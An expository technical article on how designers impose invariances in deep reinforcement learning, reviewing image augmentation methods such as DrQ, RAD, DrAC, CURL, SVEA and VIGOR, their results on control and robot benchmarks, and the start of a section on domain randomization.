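# Image augmentation and domain randomization as designer-imposed invariances in deep reinforcement learning

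## Invariance in reinforcement learning and who decides it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot arm, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, often from camera images. Details that don't matter to the task, such as the colour of a wall, the time of day or the pattern on a tablecloth, also change the pixels, and the network can come to depend on any of them. Designers therefore decide in advance which differences the agent should ignore, and train it so that its behaviour stays the same when those differences appear.

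Invariance means that an output (an action, a value, a reward or an embedding) stays the same when the input changes in a given way. Sensitivity means that an output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task. A useful agent needs both, because a robot that ignored all its input would be invariant to every change but unable to pick anything up. Nuisance variation is any difference in the input that should affect neither what the agent does nor how anyone judges its behaviour. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding which differences count as nuisance variation and who gets to make that decision.

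### The parts of an agent

At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, usually written π(a|o), the probability of action a given observation o. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

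Many reinforcement learning algorithms use two networks, an actor and a critic, as described in the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025). The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The actor improves by using the gap between that estimate and what then happens. The estimate is often a Q-value, Q(o,a), which is the expected return after taking action a on seeing observation o and following the policy from then on. When the observations are images, an encoder first turns each image into an embedding, a vector of features that the later layers use. Those layers cannot recover any feature that the encoder drops.

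The reward may come from a formula that an engineer writes or from a reward model, a network that learns from human data to score behaviour. A reward model has its own encoder, so it too can ignore differences that should affect the score.

Much current robotics starts from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, review 89 works in and around this area. In their notation, the policy is still a distribution over actions given an observation, but the observation now combines the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and the output is usually a short sequence of future actions. Engineers take a network pretrained on web images and text and fine-tune it on robot data, by default with supervised learning. Reinforcement learning can follow.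 RECAP, for example, trains a value function, which serves as the critic, on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions together.

Pretraining on this scale has not resolved the question of invariance. Kadam and Parsa describe evidence that some of these models score almost perfectly on a benchmark but fail after small changes to the scene. An agent may also stay capable in new situations but pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. This problem, called goal misgeneralization, is harder to notice than outright failure.

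### When a change is safe to ignore

Computer vision has a simple test. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when someone turns it upside down, so a classifier should give both versions the same label. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, pointed out that control tasks differ, because in many cases a flip or a rotation would not preserve the reward. They stated the condition in terms of value instead. Write T for a transformation of the observation. T is safe to ignore when

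Q(o,a) = Q(T(o),a) for every observation o and every action a.

Under this condition, each action has the same value after the change as before it. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, add a second condition, π(·|o) = π(·|T(o)), which requires the policy to respond to both images in the same way. For an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, the second condition follows from the first, ties aside. But the actor is usually a network separate from the critic, and its output can change sharply on an altered image even when the true values have not changed. Yuan and colleagues plotted an agent's actions and found that they stayed close to the original ones under small random shifts but changed drastically under random convolution, which passes the image through a layer of random weights.

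The equation describes the task, so whether Q stays the same under T depends on the environment and the reward. Designers can train a network to give the same output under T even when Q changes, and this is how an invariance does harm.

Whether a transformation is safe also depends on its size. Kostrikov and colleagues shifted images of 84 by 84 pixels by up to four pixels in each direction, which leaves nearly everything in view. A shift of forty pixels could push the target out of the frame. Q also depends on the reward, so a transformation that is safe under one reward may be unsafe under another. Recolouring the mugs in an image is harmless if the reward is for fetching any mug, but not if it is for fetching the blue one.

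### When the action has to change too

Some changes to an observation leave the agent's expected return the same but change the action it should take. For example, mirroring the view through a car's windscreen turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand one. The road is no harder to drive, but the correct steering angle switches sign. This is called equivariance, meaning that the output changes with the input by a known rule.

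van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, give the general form. If L transforms the input and K transforms the output, a function f is equivariant when f(L[x]) = K[f(x)]. Invariance is the special case in which K does nothing. Their example is the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where a pole falling to the right calls for the mirror image of the response to a pole falling to the left. The value of the situation is the same in both cases, so the state's value should be invariant and the policy equivariant. For Q the relation is Q(o,a) = Q(L[o],K[a]), with the action transformed too, whereas the condition for ignoring a change holds the action fixed. Grasping has the same structure. As Lin, Rojas and Au (2025), in *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation*, explain, when an object rotates in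 the plane the best grasp has to rotate with it.

Driving systems that learn from recorded steering use both augmentations that keep the steering angle and augmentations that change it. *AutoDRIVE* (2022), a technical report, describes one augmentation that sets a frame's brightness at random between 0.25 (dark) and 1.75 (bright) and keeps the angle, and another that flips the frame horizontally and negates the angle. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the same flip, but only on the centre camera. Flipping a side camera's frame would swap the left and right viewpoints and make that camera's steering correction wrong. Such corrections can be small. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, *Augmenting Imitation Experience via Equivariant Representations* (2021) adds 0.05 to the centre camera's steering angle for the left camera's image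 and subtracts 0.05 for the right camera's image.

Whether a transformation is safe depends on the task, and someone has to know the task well enough to judge. Even the sideways shift, which Kostrikov and colleagues treat as ignorable, matters in driving. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) uses a horizontal shift to imitate a car in a different position on the road, and adds a matching offset to the steering angle. A designer who carried the shift over from a simulated walking task without adjusting the angle would train the car to disregard its place in the lane.

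### Altering the simulator and altering the picture

Designers usually impose an invariance by exposing the agent to variation during training while keeping the reward the same. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) separates two ways of introducing this variation by a mapping q, which turns the state of the world into an image. Domain randomization acts before q, by randomizing simulator settings such as textures, lighting, camera pose or friction. Image augmentation acts after q, by shifting, recolouring or overlaying the image.

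Augmentation needs no access to the simulator, so it also works on recordings from a real robot. Lin and colleagues note that it also reuses old data, while randomization has to collect new data. But randomization can change objects individually. A simulator can repaint the table without changing the target, whereas a filter that recolours the whole image recolours the target too. Mozifian and colleagues give the example of an arm that must reach a red goal. If the augmentation changes the goal's colour, the image no longer matches the reward. They consider a change valid if it preserves both the reward and the dynamics (how the world responds to actions). They argue that the change need not look realistic, as long as it varies the things that will vary in the real world.

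They also tested whether training on varied images is enough to make an embedding invariant. They trained policies in simulation and ran each one ten times on a real Jaco arm with seven joints. A policy trained on both augmented and randomized images touched the target in 5 of 10 trials. Another policy, trained with an extra objective that makes distances between embeddings match differences in present and future reward, succeeded in 8, and a variant with a further penalty succeeded in 7. Ten trials are too few to rank the methods with any confidence, but a plot of the embeddings is more informative. Without the extra objective, the encoder did not place equivalent states near one another when the background changed, so training on varied images had not made its embedding invariant.

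The paper covers only randomization that changes the rendering. Randomized physics fits the definition less well because it changes the best action. For example, a mug on a stickier table needs a harder push. The agent then has to either learn one policy that handles the whole range of friction or infer the friction from how the mug moves.

Generative models have since made the two techniques harder to tell apart. *ReShoot* (2026) applies domain randomization to recorded demonstrations, using a generative model instead of a renderer and keeping the recorded actions as training labels. *DemoFoundry* (2026) compares two datasets built from the same demonstrations. One was made by manually configuring materials, background colours and lighting in a simulator, and the other by editing a text prompt for a video model that re-rendered the demonstrations photorealistically. Under altered lighting,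 the vision-language-action model π0.5 put a can on a tray in 18 of 30 real trials after training on the re-rendered data and in 2 of 30 after training on the randomized simulation. This result is in tension with the 2020 claim that realism is unnecessary, although the tasks and models are very different.

### A robot carrying coffee

Research on how robots learn from people repeatedly uses versions of a scene in which a home robot carries a mug of coffee to someone's desk, past an open laptop. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses a robot with a coffee mug to illustrate which aspects of a task a robot might represent, and argues that the representation must reflect what people care about as well as be good enough for the motion. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates the scene with a robot arm and four features that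 matter: distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table and how upright the cup is. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the simulated person gives zero weight.

A designer preparing such a robot for sale might declare the wall colour, the lamp and the mug's material irrelevant.

Wall colour is about as safe as an invariance gets, because no route, grip or speed depends on it and repainting leaves Q unchanged. The lamp needs more care because the robot should ignore its effect on brightness and shadows but not the lamp itself, which can stand in the way. Randomizing the lighting is therefore reasonable, but pasting lamps in and out of the images while keeping the recorded actions could train the arm to move straight through one.

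Whether a mug's material matters depends on the user. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that saw ceramic and metal mugs in the factory and then meets a glass one in a customer's home. If the customer wants all mugs handled alike, material is nuisance variation, and the designer can reuse the actions for a ceramic mug as training data for the glass one. Another customer may consider the glass object a cup, so "get my mug" does not refer to it. The two customers have different reward functions and hence different Q-functions, so changing the mug from ceramic to glass satisfies the definition only for the first customer. The designer cannot tell from the image which customer's view applies. Peng and colleagues conclude that designers cannot know beforehand which concepts are irrelevant.

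Object colour raises the same problem. *DemoFoundry* lists a green bottle as one of the changes in appearance that a robot should cope with. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences in robot manipulation, includes users who prefer green objects and others who prefer red or bigger ones.

A robot's set of features may lack something relevant, include something irrelevant, or define a feature too narrowly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts with an example of the first problem, in which a user complains, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", to a robot whose features do not include the laptop. A feature is too narrow if, for example, it covers only one laptop when the user means all electronics. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) treat avoiding electronics as the preference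 of a cautious user, which the instruction alone does not reveal.

Augmentation can unintentionally train a policy to ignore the laptop. *Augmentron* (2026) describes a pipeline that preserves the robot and the task objects and varies the rest of the scene. Replacing half of a real dataset with its output improved performance on every task in all three visual conditions tested. Someone still has to specify which objects belong to the task, and for "bring me my coffee" they would probably name only the mug, so the pipeline would vary the laptop along with the rest of the scene.

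Invariances can come from the designer, who fixes them before the robot leaves the factory, or from the people the agent serves. Those people can state what matters to them, correct the robot, or answer similarity queries, in which a person sees three behaviours and picks the two most alike. A designer's list takes little effort to write and applies to every training image, but it rests on a guess about people the designer has never met. Asking those people takes their time, and they can answer only about differences that someone thought to show them. Merker and colleagues combine the two approaches by having a language model estimate which features are irrelevant and asking the person only about features that the person's own demonstrations left unclear.

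## Image augmentation and where it enters training

A designer who wants an agent to ignore the colour of the walls must choose how to alter the images and which part of training receives them: the actor, the critic, the encoder or the targets that the critic learns to predict. The second choice can matter more, because the same altered images can improve a policy when they go to the critic and ruin it when they go to the actor.

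### What each transformation trains the agent to ignore

The random shift is the mildest of the common transformations. Kostrikov and colleagues pad an 84-by-84-pixel image with four pixels on each side by repeating the edge pixels, then cut a random 84-by-84 square out of the resulting 92-by-92 image. The square can start at nine positions along each axis, so one image yields 81 versions, including the original. The largest shift along either axis is four pixels, about 4.8 percent of the image's width. If the image spans a metre of table, that is just under five centimetres. The agent learns to ignore small changes in the scene's position in the frame, like those caused by nudging the camera. The shift moves everything in the image together, so the gap between a gripper and a mug stays the same.

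A random crop both moves the scene and hides part of it. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) renders images at 100 by 100 pixels and cuts out a random 84-by-84 patch, which discards about 29 percent of the picture. Two crops of the same scene can be offset by up to 16 pixels, or 19 percent of the patch's width. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested the movement and the masking separately. Moving the image within a larger empty frame produced the benefit, while masking the margins did almost nothing. In some cases, a frame only two pixels larger than the image was enough.

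Colour jitter converts the image to hue, saturation and brightness and adds noise to each. This trains the agent to ignore lighting, paint colour and the colour of objects such as a mug. Grayscale removes colour entirely from a random share of the images. Random convolution changes colours and textures but leaves most outlines recognisable. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as part of network randomization, which also regularized the agent's features.

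Random overlay blends the observation o with an unrelated photograph m:

õ = (1 − α)o + αm

At α = 0.5, blending a scene pixel of brightness 200 with a photograph pixel of brightness 100 gives 150. The agent learns to ignore whatever the photograph adds, such as clutter or a different background. The blend also halves the contrast of the real scene, so faint details become harder to detect. None of these transformations distinguishes the mug from the wall behind it. Task-aware masking and PAIR-VLA are attempts to make that distinction.

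Most agents receive three or four consecutive frames at once so the network can work out how fast things are moving. Laskin and colleagues apply the same random alteration to every frame in such a stack. If they shifted each frame separately, a stationary mug would appear to move.

The best transformation varies from task to task. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates, and tested them on new levels. In BigFish, with 100 training levels, an agent trained without augmentation scored 1.9, random crop raised the score to 5.4, and random convolution lowered it to 1.0. In Jumper, with 200 training levels, no transformation beat training without augmentation. But in a modified version of another game, CoinRun, whose test levels had unfamiliar backgrounds, floors and characters, random convolution and colour jitter helped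 more than cropping. This is unsurprising, since the test levels differed from the training levels in appearance, which those two transformations vary and cropping does not.

### Replacing the training images

The methods differ mainly in how they change the critic's training, so it helps to start with the unaltered version. After each step the agent stores the observation o, the action a, the reward r and the next observation o′ in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience. Training draws samples from the buffer and adjusts the critic to reduce

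(Q(o,a) − y)², where y = r + γQ̄(o′,a′).

Here y is the target, a′ is the action the actor would choose at o′, and Q̄ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. The critic thus learns partly from its own earlier estimates, and errors in those estimates can compound.

Laskin and colleagues' method, RAD, leaves the algorithm alone and swaps the images. With T and T′ as two random draws of the transformation, the critic now reduces

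(Q(T(o),a) − [r + γQ̄(T′(o′),a′)])².

The network becomes more invariant only because it trains on many versions of an image paired with the same action and reward. No term in the loss compares an altered image with its original.

This alone greatly improved scores on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks with simulated bodies, each scored up to 1,000. After 500,000 steps, a simulated running cheetah scored 728 with RAD and 197 with the same algorithm on unaltered images. An agent that read the joint positions instead of images scored 795. Laskin and colleagues mapped where the encoder responded most strongly in images of a walking figure. The response was concentrated at the forward knee without augmentation, but spread along the edges of the whole body with random crops.

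Swapping the images causes trouble in a different family of algorithms, as Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then updates the policy on it. To keep track of how far the policy has moved, it weights each action by the ratio

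π_new(a|o) / π_old(a|o).

Before the first update, PPO's old and new policies are identical, so the ratio of their action probabilities should be exactly 1. If the designer alters the images only during the update, the ratio becomes π_new(a|T(o)) / π_old(a|o). If the actor gives "jump" a probability of 0.5 on the original image o and 0.1 on a recoloured version T(o), the ratio is 0.2, as if the policy had changed drastically, although none of its weights have changed. In three Procgen games, Raileanu and colleagues found that PPO with grayscale or random convolution applied this way did much worse than PPO with no augmentation.

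### Averaging the value targets

DrQ, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, makes more use of the assumption that a transformation is safe. If every altered version of o′ has the same true value, any disagreement among the critic's estimates for those versions must be error, and averaging will reduce it. The target becomes

y = r + γ(1/K) Σₖ Q̄(Tₖ(o′),a′ₖ),

where the sum runs over K altered copies of the next observation and a′ₖ is the actor's choice on copy k. The critic's loss is likewise averaged over M altered copies of o. Kostrikov and colleagues mostly use K = M = 2. With two independent draws, the variance that the transformation adds to the target falls by half. With K = M = 1 the method is essentially RAD.

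The averaging is valid only if the invariance holds. If a shift were large enough to change the true value, the critic would learn to ignore a real difference as if it were noise.

Kostrikov and colleagues also showed that random shifts counter overfitting. They trained the same algorithm with five encoders ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. On unaltered images the larger encoders did worse, a sign of overfitting, but with random shifts all five performed about equally well. After 500,000 steps, DrQ scored 921 on the walking task, close to the 964 of an agent given the joint positions. Within a year or so this kind of augmentation was routine, and *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) called it an essential component of several recent algorithms.

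In these experiments the test scenes looked like the training scenes, so the gains came from learning faster from limited data. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would work in a new kitchen.

Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, examined the data-saving effect separately. They considered only transformations that yield transitions the environment could have produced, such as moving a navigating agent to another spot on the plane and adjusting its next position and reward to match. They left out image augmentation because the simulator would never render most recoloured or overlaid frames. In their navigation example, doubling the data with moved copies worked nearly as well as collecting eight times as much real experience.

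They then looked for the reason in robot tasks that give reward only on success. Covering a wider range of situations and actions often helped much more than adding examples of success. Making fewer updates per altered transition also helped, and some tasks were solvable only when that number was low enough. RAD draws a fresh alteration for each update and then discards it, so it already reuses altered data very little. It is less clear whether the finding about coverage carries over to images, since a shifted image shows the same physical situation as the original.

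### Penalising disagreement and choosing the transformation automatically

Raileanu and colleagues avoided the faulty ratio by keeping altered images out of PPO's main objective. Their method, DrAC, uses the altered images only in two penalties:

G_π = KL[π(·|o) ‖ π(·|T(o))]

G_V = (V(o) − V(T(o)))²

J = J_PPO − α_r(G_π + G_V)

KL measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they match. V(o) is the critic's estimate of the return from o, and α_r sets the strength of the penalties. One term penalizes changes in value and the other penalizes changes in the policy, matching the two conditions for a safe transformation. These penalties explicitly train the agent to give the same outputs for both images, whereas with RAD it has to learn this from the data.

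Across all 16 Procgen games, DrAC averaged 138 on unseen levels when it used the best transformation for each game, on a scale where plain PPO scores 100. RAD with its best transformations averaged 131. Penalising only the actor lowered DrAC's average to 127 and penalising only the critic lowered it to 115, so both penalties contributed. Network randomization scored only 78, even though random convolution had done well on the recoloured version of CoinRun.

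Finding the best transformation for each game by trial would mean training an agent many times over. Raileanu and colleagues instead let the agent choose during a single run from a menu of eight: crop, grayscale, cutout (a small black patch), cutout-colour (a patch in a random colour), flip, rotation, random convolution and colour jitter. Before update t, the algorithm picks the transformation f with the highest value of

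R̄(f) + c√(log t / N(f)),

where R̄(f) is the average return in recent episodes that followed updates with f, N(f) is the number of times the algorithm has already picked f, and c controls how much it experiments. The first term favours transformations that have worked, and the second favours those it has rarely tried. The choice settled on colour jitter for the game Ninja and on crop for Dodgeball.

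This automatic version scored 19 percent above PPO on the training levels and 40 percent above it on unseen ones, about the same as picking the best transformation in advance. On unseen levels, a uniformly random choice scored only 3 percent above PPO, while using crop for every game scored 33 percent above it, so most of the gain was available without choosing a transformation for each game. The best transformation would also have been hard to guess from a game's appearance. Random convolution worked best in Jumper but not in Ninja, which looks similar. Ninja shared its best transformation with Miner, which looks quite different.

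The designer still chooses the candidate transformations, which even include flip, though it is unsafe in many control tasks. The algorithm can drop such a transformation because it lowers the return during training, but it can't detect one that hides a feature that matters only after training.

The penalties did not make the agent fully invariant either. Raileanu and colleagues took training images, replaced the background, which had no effect on the game, with one from another game, and compared the agent's action probabilities before and after. On a measure where zero means identical, the divergence was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for DrAC with automatic choice.

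### Matching the embeddings

Srinivas and colleagues imposed the invariance earlier in the network, on the encoder. Their method, CURL, makes two random crops of the same observation and trains the encoder to recognise that they belong together. The loss is

L = −log [exp(qᵀWk₊) / (exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ))].

Here q is the embedding of one crop, k₊ is the embedding of the other, the kᵢ are embeddings of crops from other observations in the batch, and W is a learned matrix. The loss is small when q resembles k₊ more than any of the others. A second encoder, whose weights are gradually updated toward those of the main encoder, produces the k embeddings. This loss and the critic's loss train the main encoder at the same time.

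This loss trains the encoder to keep different observations apart, so it encourages some sensitivity as well as invariance. But the loss does not take the reward into account, so it also pushes apart the embeddings of two frames that differ only in the wallpaper, even though the agent should treat them alike.

After 100,000 steps on the DeepMind Control Suite, CURL's median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, then a leading method. On 26 Atari games, its median score was 17.5 percent of human level, compared with 14.4 percent for the earlier method SimPLe, although SimPLe had a higher mean. RAD, released within weeks by an overlapping team, did not use CURL's contrastive loss. It still beat CURL on all six control tasks that both papers report, scoring 728 to CURL's 518 on the cheetah task, for example. Since CURL also trains its actor and critic on cropped images, much of its advantage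 over earlier methods may have come from the crops.

### Keeping the target clean

Shifts and crops worked well with these methods, but stronger transformations often slowed or stopped learning. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, traced the problem to two causes. First, RAD and DrQ alter the next observation as well as the current one, so the target y changes with every random draw and the critic must keep adjusting to it. Second, when the critic trains only on altered images and cannot fit them well, those images dominate its updates and worsen its estimates for unaltered images too.

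Their method, SVEA, computes the target from the clean next observation and trains the critic on a clean and an altered copy of the current one:

L = α(Q(o,a) − y)² + β(Q(T(o),a) − y)², with α = β = 0.5.

The critic learns to predict the same fixed target for both images. The actor trains only on clean images, but it can still become more robust because it shares the critic's encoder, which only the critic's loss updates. In the experiments, even the "clean" images were slightly augmented, because every method, including SVEA, applied small random shifts throughout.

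Across six transformations and five tasks, SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of 30 cases. In tests with randomly recoloured scenes, a SVEA agent trained with random convolution scored 961 at catching a ball in a cup, while DrQ with shifts alone scored 365. On the walking task, they scored 760 and 520. The choice of transformation still mattered. When the test scenes had natural videos as backgrounds, SVEA with random convolution scored 612 on the walking task, below DrQ's 682, while SVEA with overlays scored 819.

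Results were similar for a simulated robot arm. In test scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, the arm trained with SVEA pushed a cube to its goal in 48 percent of attempts. With DrQ, the success rate was 26 percent using shifts alone and 12 percent when random convolution was added.

In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) still computed the target from clean images but returned to altering the actor's inputs. Their method, SADA, updates both the actor and the critic using altered images alongside clean ones, which they concluded was the most effective arrangement. By 2024, research on small convolutional networks had largely settled on altering the inputs of the actor and the critic and leaving the target alone.

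### Vision-language-action models

In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) tested whether that recipe works for large pretrained robot policies. They used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which had already learned from demonstrations of LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten simulated tabletop tasks. They trained each model further with PPO for 300 epochs of 512 episodes. They froze the large vision-language backbone, which does most of the image processing, and trained only a new value head, which served as the critic, and the part that produces actions.

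The robot always acted on clean images, and images were altered only during updates. The default alteration was an overlay at α = 0.5, using a bank of about 185,000 ImageNet photographs. The alternative was a shift of up to 10 pixels on 224 by 224 images, or 4.5 percent of the width, which is close to the 4.8 percent of the original DrQ shift. When only the critic received altered images, it trained on the clean and altered versions with equal weight, as in SVEA.

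The tests used 1,662 test tasks from LIBERO-Plus, which varies the LIBERO tasks. These tasks change textures, lighting, object layout, camera viewpoint or sensor noise, and the LIBERO-Plus result is the average of the success rates in these five categories. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the training tasks and on LIBERO-Plus.

| Training | π0.5, training tasks | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | GR00T N1.5, training tasks | GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Plus |
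|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 78.8 | 56.7 | 42.0 | 27.0 |
| PPO, no augmentation | 93.2 | 73.9 | 95.4 | 66.0 |
| PPO, overlay for critic | 98.0 | 81.7 | 97.4 | 66.0 |
| PPO, shift for critic | 95.8 | 78.9 | 96.4 | 76.0 |
| PPO, overlay and shift for critic | 93.6 | 75.9 | 95.4 | 69.0 |
| PPO, overlay for actor | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO, overlay for actor and critic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

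Augmenting the critic's images raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 7.8 points for π0.5 and, with the transformation that suited it better, by 10 points for GR00T. Augmenting the actor's images severely degraded both models' performance, and Grooten and Vanschoren stopped most of those runs after 100 epochs. Reinforcement learning without augmentation had already added 17 points for π0.5 and 39 for GR00T, so augmentation accounted for the smaller part of the total improvement.

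The two models benefited most from different transformations. Overlays, which change the image's appearance, helped π0.5 most with sensor noise, raising its success rate from 40.7 to 67.8 percent. Shifts, which change the framing, helped GR00T most with new camera viewpoints, from 39.4 to 58.8 percent, and with new layouts, from 62.3 to 77.1 percent. Overlays improved GR00T's performance under noise but lowered it under new viewpoints and textures, so its average did not change. Grooten and Vanschoren advise choosing the transformation that resembles the model's weakest category. To follow this advice, a designer must know that category beforehand, and a home robot may meet changes that no benchmark includes.

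The strength of the overlay mattered less. For π0.5, every value of α from 0.1 to 0.9 gave between 76.6 and 81.7 percent, compared with 73.9 percent without augmentation. At α = 0.9, the real scene makes up only a tenth of the blended image, so a person would struggle to see the scene.

#### How the critic changes an actor that receives only clean images

In SVEA the actor benefits because the critic reshapes the encoder they share. That route is closed here, since the backbone is frozen. What remains is the advantage, a number that PPO computes for each action to express how much better or worse things went than the critic expected. The calculation starts from the one-step surprise

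δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

and adds up later surprises with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Grooten and Vanschoren set γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The actor then changes in the direction of ∇log π(aₜ|oₜ)·Aₜ, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the gripper moves towards a bowl, no reward has arrived yet, and the critic's estimate correctly rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The surprise is 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.093, so this step counts in favour of the move. Now suppose the critic has learned to associate a shadow on the table with failure, and the arm casts one as it moves. If the shadow lowers the estimate to 0.55, the surprise is about −0.056, and the step counts against the same good move. A critic that has to give the same score to the scene with and without a photograph laid over it is less able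 to rely on the shadow. The actor then gets better feedback on its actions, even though it receives only clean images.

This account is an inference from the set-up. The inference is strongest for π0.5, whose value head takes its input directly from the frozen backbone. GR00T's value head takes its input from the part of the model that produces actions, which is trained, so the critic may have a second way to influence the actor. Grooten and Vanschoren expect larger gains if the backbone is unfrozen, because altered images could then change the visual features as well, but they have not yet tested this.

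#### How far the result reaches

A mismatch in PPO's ratio probably explains the collapse. The robot collected its experience on clean images, so updating the actor on overlaid images creates the mismatch that Raileanu and colleagues described in 2020. The training records are consistent with this explanation. When the actor received altered images, each update changed the policy a lot, and PPO clipped a larger share of the updates because their ratios were too far from 1.

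Grooten and Vanschoren present their finding as the opposite of SADA's, but the two set-ups differ in more than the size of the network. SADA's actor trains on a mixture of clean and altered images, while theirs trained only on altered images. SADA also builds on algorithms that learn from a replay buffer and do not use PPO's ratio. Grooten and Vanschoren did not try a DrAC-style penalty, which would leave the ratio intact. Their experiments are strong evidence against replacing the actor's images during PPO, since both models failed completely, but they do not show whether a gentler method could make the actor itself invariant.

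The size of the gains is less certain than the collapse, because each configuration had a single training run. Grooten and Vanschoren evaluated one fixed model of each type twice and found differences of 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T, but this measures only the noise in testing. A second training run could differ by much more. For camera viewpoints and sensor noise, the two categories behind most of π0.5's gain, the result also depended on when training stopped. The run without augmentation was ahead for much of training, by as much as 12 points at epoch 200, and the augmented run overtook it only in the last quarter.

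Giving the actor and critic different images also increases computation. They normally share one pass through the backbone, so this requires a second pass in every update. Designers can process both versions of the images together if they have enough memory. All the experiments took place in simulation, with one benchmark family and one learning algorithm.

### Agents that plan with a learned model

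Some agents learn a model of how the world changes and use it to plan. The encoder turns an image into an embedding z, and a dynamics network d predicts the next embedding from z and an action. The agent applies d several times in a row to compare possible futures. An unfamiliar background can distort z, and the error can then grow each time the agent applies d.

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, address both problems. Their method splits each training batch in half. One half gets a random shift, which they call weak augmentation, and the other half gets a shift followed by an overlay, which they call strong. The dynamics network starts from either kind of image but always has to predict the embedding of a weakly altered next image:

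L = ‖d(z,a) − z′_weak‖²

This repeats at every step of the imagined future. A second loss keeps the encoder's outputs close for weakly and strongly augmented versions of the same frame. The target is still nearly clean, as in SVEA, but it is an embedding instead of a value.

Park and colleagues trained agents in ordinary scenes and tested them under seven kinds of visual change, with ten training runs per method. On the DeepMind Control Suite, VIGOR averaged 778, compared with 599 for TD-MPC2, the planning agent it builds on, and 752 for the best competing method. On Robosuite, a set of robot manipulation tasks, VIGOR averaged 132 and the same competitor averaged 92, a lead of 43.6 percent. A few very high scores account for part of that lead, which shrinks to 16 percent when the average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores. VIGOR also raised the scores of DreamerV3, a differently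 built planning agent, on both benchmarks.

VIGOR scored higher with the split batch than with either overlays or shifts applied to the whole batch. On two control tasks, where the test changes were moderate, overlays alone reached 48 percent of VIGOR's score and shifts alone reached 83 percent, because the stronger alterations from overlays disrupted learning. On two Robosuite tasks, where the test changes were severe, overlays alone reached 62 percent and shifts alone reached 47 percent, because the weaker alterations from shifts gave too little protection.

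When Park and colleagues replaced the overlay with random convolution or with a transformation that masks some of the image's spatial frequencies, the agents remained robust on the three tasks tested. Camera rotation was still difficult for the agents. Shifts and overlays don't rotate the scene or change its perspective, so the agents had not encountered such changes in training.

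## Domain randomization in simulators

A simulator can show an agent a table from a new angle or make the table more slippery. Image augmentation can do neither, because it starts from an existing picture. Domain randomization varies such properties during training, in the hope that, with enough variety, the real world will look like one more random draw.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, set out the usual procedure:

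1. The designer chooses which settings to vary, collects them in a vector ξ, and gives each one a lowest and a highest value.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws every setting uniformly from its range and builds an environment with those values.
3. The agent acts in that environment until the episode ends.
4. The training algorithm updates the policy on the recorded episodes, and the loop returns to step 2 with a new ξ.

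Over many episodes, this trains the policy to maximise

E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [J(π, ξ)],

where J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in the simulator with settings ξ, and p(ξ) is the distribution the designer chose. Because the objective is an average, it puts little pressure on the policy to handle rare settings. If a policy always succeeds in 95 percent of the draws and always fails in the rest, it still scores 0.95.

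### Appearance, spatial and dynamics settings

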